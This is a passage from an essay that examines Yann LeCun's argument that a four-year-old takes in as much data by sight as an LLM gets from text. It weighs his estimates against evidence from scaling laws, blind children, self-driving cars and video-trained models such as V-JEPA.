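| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 130 times as much |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 13 times as much |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun, 2025) | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 times as much |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² | about a twelfth |
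| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | less than a thousandth |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7 × 10⁷ | less than a millionth |

The child's total can therefore range from 70 megabytes to 70,000 terabytes, depending on where it is measured. LeCun told Fridman that 10¹⁵ bytes had reached the child's visual cortex, but he had calculated this from the capacity of the optic nerve, and the cortex may receive far less.

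Still, the optic nerve is a sensible place to measure, because everything the brain learns by sight has to pass through it. The cones' output is mostly repetition, which the retina removes before the signal reaches the brain. The figure of 10 bits a second comes from tasks such as typing and solving a Rubik's cube, which few toddlers can do. It also describes what people do with their senses, which is a poor measure of what they could learn from them, just as an LLM's output rate would be a poor measure of its training data.

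LeCun's figure for the child also leaves out senses other than vision. He told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to vision's and that hearing has a little less, which would nearly triple the child's total. The LessWrong post's author guesses that the other senses would roughly double it. In a comment there, Byrnes recalled, without checking, that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, which is why he thinks any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. He added that the figure for AI models is incomplete too, because frontier models now train on images as well as text.

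### Counting words instead of bytes

In language alone, the LLM gets far more data than the child. The LessWrong post that Byrnes commented on estimates that a child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. This round number comes from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child gets. Extrapolating from recordings of younger children gives only tens of millions. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens are about 20 trillion words, or 200,000 times the 100 million. The post describes the gap as roughly four orders of magnitude, a factor of ten thousand, but its own figures give more than five.

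The gap has widened quickly. Frank (2023) compared children's language with LLMs' training data and gave a figure of 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. LeCun's current figure is 60 times that, while children presumably hear about as much speech as before.

For a four-year-old, the difference is larger still. The recordings suggest that young children hear a few million words a year from adults. At three million a year, a child would have heard 12 million by the age of four, and the LLM would have trained on well over a million times as many. At LeCun's three bytes per token, the child's words would fill about 54 megabytes, or half a millionth of the data he estimates the child took in through the eyes.

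## What the data comparison shows about learning from text

### From the volume of data to the limits of LLMs

LeCun uses the arithmetic to argue that text is not enough. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that a system could probably build a world model by learning to predict, but most probably not by predicting words, because in language "there's just not enough information there". The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

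1. By the age of four, a child has received at least as much data by sight as the largest LLMs have from text.
2. Most of what the child knows about the physical world comes from that data.
3. Text does not contain this knowledge.
4. Human-level AI needs this knowledge.
5. Therefore training on text alone cannot produce human-level AI.

The claim about volume is roughly true on LeCun's current figures, but it does little to support the rest of his argument, because the amount of data a learner receives doesn't show how much it learns from that data. A chart in LeCun's Harvard slides is better evidence that children learn physics by looking and touching. It shows babies working out object permanence, solidity and gravity within about their first year, when most have barely begun to talk. But LeCun goes too far when he tells Fridman that nothing we learn in the first few years has anything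 to do with language, since four-year-olds ask many questions and learn from the answers.

If "human-level" means having all the abilities people have, as LeCun used the term with Manyika, then human-level AI needs physical knowledge by definition. That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because an LLM that can't load a dishwasher would fall short of human level even if it did better mathematics than anyone alive.

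Fridman suggested that language might already hold enough accumulated wisdom for a system to build a world model from it. LeCun disagrees, arguing that people do much of their thinking about physical things without words, as when they picture a water bottle rotated by 90 degrees or plan something to make out of wood. It is plausible that people seldom write this kind of knowledge down.

LeCun's complaint about the low bandwidth of text is weaker. Bandwidth is a rate, and it limits a person, who would need hundreds of thousands of years to read an LLM's training text, but the LLM processes all of it during training.

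### What changes if the volumes are equal

In 2024 LeCun could explain a child's better grasp of the physical world by the quantity of data, since he thought the child had about fifty times as much as an LLM. On his newer figures, the two take in about the same number of bytes, so quantity can't explain why only the child can carry a full cup across a room. The explanation has to be the kind of data, the way of learning, or what each learner starts out with. The comparison can't show which, because a child and an LLM differ in all three.

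LeCun notes on his Harvard slide that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that people upload that much video to YouTube in 30 minutes. At that rate, one day of uploads matches the waking hours of 48 four-year-olds. If a shortage of visual data were the obstacle, developers could have overcome it years ago.

YouTube videos differ from what a child sees, however, because somebody else decided where to point the camera and when to cut. A child turns to look at whatever is puzzling, and drops a spoon a second time to see whether it falls again. One commenter on the LessWrong post that Byrnes discussed makes this point about human learning in general, arguing that people can seek out the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while LLMs learn mostly from material that others produced. This matters for LeCun's own proposal because a world model has to predict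 the results of actions, and most videos don't record what anyone was trying to do.

LeCun's argument that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, which Le records, concerns the kind of data as well as the amount. Video is predictable partly because objects persist, fall and block one another from view, so a system that learns to predict video may have to learn those regularities. Text is predictable because of grammar, subject matter and what people tend to say. This difference is a better reason to train on video than the byte count, and it would hold even if text had more bytes.

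There is separate evidence that the way of learning matters. Children learn to talk from less than a millionth of the words an LLM gets, and a bigger network would not close that gap. A comment under the LessWrong post passes on a calculation based on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The law estimates a language model's prediction error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

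error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that no model could avoid, and A and B are constants. The researchers estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. When developers divide their computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. With an infinitely large network, the size term would be zero, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. The network could reach that error with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. The comment rounds this to ten.

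The law describes networks that start untrained and see each text about once. According to the LessWrong post, networks learn more from a text by training on it several times. Even so, a factor of ten is far smaller than a factor of a million, which supports LeCun's view that current methods lack something but doesn't show that the missing thing is vision.

### Blind and deafblind people

Byrnes observes that people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as smart and competent as everyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He takes this as evidence that abundant sensory data doesn't explain human intelligence.

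The size of the problem for LeCun depends on how much data the other senses carry. If vision makes up more than 99% of all sensory data, as Byrnes recalled, then by LeCun's current figure for vision, a blind four-year-old would have received less than 1.2 × 10¹² bytes, or about a 77th of the LLM's text. If vision and hearing together make up more than 99.5%, a deafblind child would have received less than a 150th of that text.

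If touch carries about as much data as vision, as LeCun believes, a blind child would still receive about as much data as the text contains. But the number of nerve fibres makes this doubtful. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, estimated that about 230,000 fibres carry touch from the skin, compared with two million from the eyes. At LeCun's one byte per fibre per second, touch would supply 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes by the age of four, a seventh of the text. Each touch fibre would have to carry about nine times as much data as an optic nerve fibre for touch to match vision.

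The example of blind people seriously weakens the argument from quantity. If a child can understand the world with a fraction of the usual sensory data, it is harder to argue that text fails because it contains too few bytes. LeCun also made a broader claim to Fridman, that intelligence needs "some grounding in some reality", possibly a simulated one. The example is less of a problem for this claim, because blind children still handle objects, move around and find out what their actions do.

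### Models that train on more than text

The leading models are now multimodal, meaning they train on images, sound or video as well as text. LeCun's conclusion is about training on text alone, so it does not cover them.

LeCun told Fridman that developers usually add vision by training a separate network to turn an image into a list of tokens, which the LLM receives along with the words. He called the results "hacks", because the systems had not been trained on video and did not understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment". His claim about video was already too sweeping, since Google had announced its first Gemini models three months earlier and said their training data included video and audio.

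LeCun gave Manyika a more basic objection in 2026. He said many people had decided to "just tokenize the world" by cutting video frames into little squares, turning each square into the same sort of vector that represents a word, and training a gigantic model to predict the next few frames. He thinks this doesn't work well, for the same reason his own attempts to predict video failed.

The difficulty of predicting pixels is an objection to training models to predict images. It doesn't directly apply to a model that receives images and answers in words, since that model never has to predict the texture of a carpet. LeCun could say that such a model learns little physics, because captions and conversations rarely require any. But he would then need evidence about what these models can do, and neither the byte count nor the difficulty of predicting pixels provides it.

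### LeCun's debate with Adam Brown

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued the other side in a public debate with LeCun moderated by the cosmologist Janna Levin. Pioneer Works introduces the recording in *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. When asked whether LLMs understand, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to TeamDay's summary of the debate, *Do LLMs Understand?*

Brown compared training an LLM to evolution, The Decoder reports. Evolution produced very complex creatures by following a simple rule, to maximise offspring, and Brown thinks training can produce understanding in the same way by reducing prediction error. He cited the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google's system outscored all but about the top dozen human contestants on problems not in its training data. He also cited studies of LLMs' internal workings, which found that the models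 develop circuits for doing mathematics without being programmed to.

This is good evidence against LeCun's claim to Fridman that an LLM doesn't really think about its answer but retrieves it. It is much weaker evidence about physical knowledge. Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, another summary, attributes to Brown the stronger claim that predicting the next token at scale requires understanding the universe. That can be true only of the parts of the universe that affect what people write. A model has to get the physics right to predict the end of a worked problem in a textbook, but it rarely has to know exactly how firmly to grip an egg to predict a sentence.

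The two also disagreed about sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Brown pointed out that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, which doesn't make the cat smarter. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, needed far more games than any grandmaster plays, but it became better than all of them. LeCun concluded instead that a machine that needs so much practice is bad at learning chess. The LessWrong post gives a more extreme example: DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II from roughly 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of playing against itself, while a person can become competitive in well under a year.

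Brown is right that slow learning need not limit the final level of skill, provided that large amounts of practice are easy to get. A chess program can play millions of games in a perfect simulation, but a robot learning to wash up would break a lot of plates. Sample efficiency therefore matters most for the physical skills that LeCun cares about, and much less for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers. LeCun also said that progress in LLMs was saturating, while Brown saw no sign of it. The evidence since the debate favours Brown, as the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with saturation.

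### The teenage driver

LeCun's example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours is a claim about sample efficiency, but those 20 hours come after 17 years of other experience. At LeCun's figure of 11 waking hours a day, which is too low for older children, that is 68,000 hours of seeing, moving and judging distances. The LessWrong post compares this to how developers train LLMs, with nearly two decades of general training followed by driving lessons that only fine-tune the result.

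Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's lessons with the whole of a self-driving system's training. But he thinks the example still holds when the comparison is fair. No known general-purpose learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after spending the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, and then practising for 30 hours in a real car. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

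The post's author disputes that last step, since a network of the necessary size might not fit in a car's computer. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment and plans with it, so it is closer to LeCun's approach than to an LLM. The author also concedes that a few ideas are missing, especially about how to train a good world model, so the two disagree mainly about how much is missing.

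Some of children's advantage may come from what they are born with, rather than from their data or their way of learning. Another commenter cites an experiment in which researchers gave a program built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. It then learned Atari-style video games nearly as efficiently as people do. Evolution may give children something similar.

Self-driving cars also undermine the idea that visual data is the remedy. Their developers never relied on text. According to the LessWrong post, these systems train on billions of miles of data. Driving one billion miles at 30 miles an hour takes 33 million hours, about 2,000 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If a system with that much visual experience still learns less efficiently than a teenager, a lack of visual data can't be the problem.

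Self-driving cars have improved a great deal. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Each service kept to a defined area, so the cars were not Level 5, which means able to drive themselves anywhere in all conditions. In an earlier interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun allowed that with enough engineering even Level 5 might be possible without common sense. A successful robotaxi therefore would not refute his view, and the lack of Level 5 cars was never strong evidence for it. The amount of data and engineering that the existing cars took is better evidence.

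### Giving machines a young animal's data

Researchers can separate the effects of the data from those of the learner by training a network on what a child or a young animal sees. For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to match frames of the video with transcripts of what people were saying at the time.

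The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures, and it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they trained it on shuffled frames and speech, it did little better than chance. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67%. An ordinary network can evidently learn the names of common objects from a small part of one child's experience. But the test covered only 22 words and didn't require the network to predict or plan anything.

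Long, Xiang and colleagues (2024) collected several hundred hours of the same kind of video from many children in *The BabyView dataset*. Networks trained on more of it got better at recognising objects and judging depth, but they still did worse than networks trained on images chosen by researchers. Children learn well from similarly messy input, so the problem seems to lie in how the networks learn.

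An experiment with chicks points the other way. Researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches, which nobody could do with a child. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood built on studies of chicks raised in chambers where the only object was an image on a screen. The chicks could later recognise the object from angles they had never seen. The researchers recreated the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around inside would see, and trained transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, on the recordings. The networks learned by treating images that appeared close together in time as similar, and they too recognised the object from new angles. For this one skill, then, a standard network did not need more data than a newborn animal, though recognising an object is very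 different from understanding how it will behave.

The most direct test of LeCun's own proposal is *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), by Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun. They showed V-JEPA, a JEPA model for video, pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen. The model predicted a summary of what would come next, and the researchers measured how far off the prediction was. A larger error on the impossible clip counted as correct, so guessing would score 50%.

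V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on a second set and 62% on a third, which used real footage. A model that predicted pixels and two multimodal LLMs, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all scored close to chance. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, less than two weeks of a small child's waking time, scored above 70% on IntPhys.

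The pixel model's result supports LeCun's argument most, because that model also learned from video and differed from V-JEPA mainly in what it had to predict. The comparison with the LLMs is less even, because the researchers read V-JEPA's answer from its prediction error, while the LLMs had to say in words which clip was impossible. Both LLMs also date from 2024 and are far behind today's.

V-JEPA's lead also depends on how simple the scenes are. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built *IntPhys 2*, a set of clips with more complex and varied scenes. People judged nearly all the clips correctly, but most of the models tested, including the newer V-JEPA 2, scored at or near chance.
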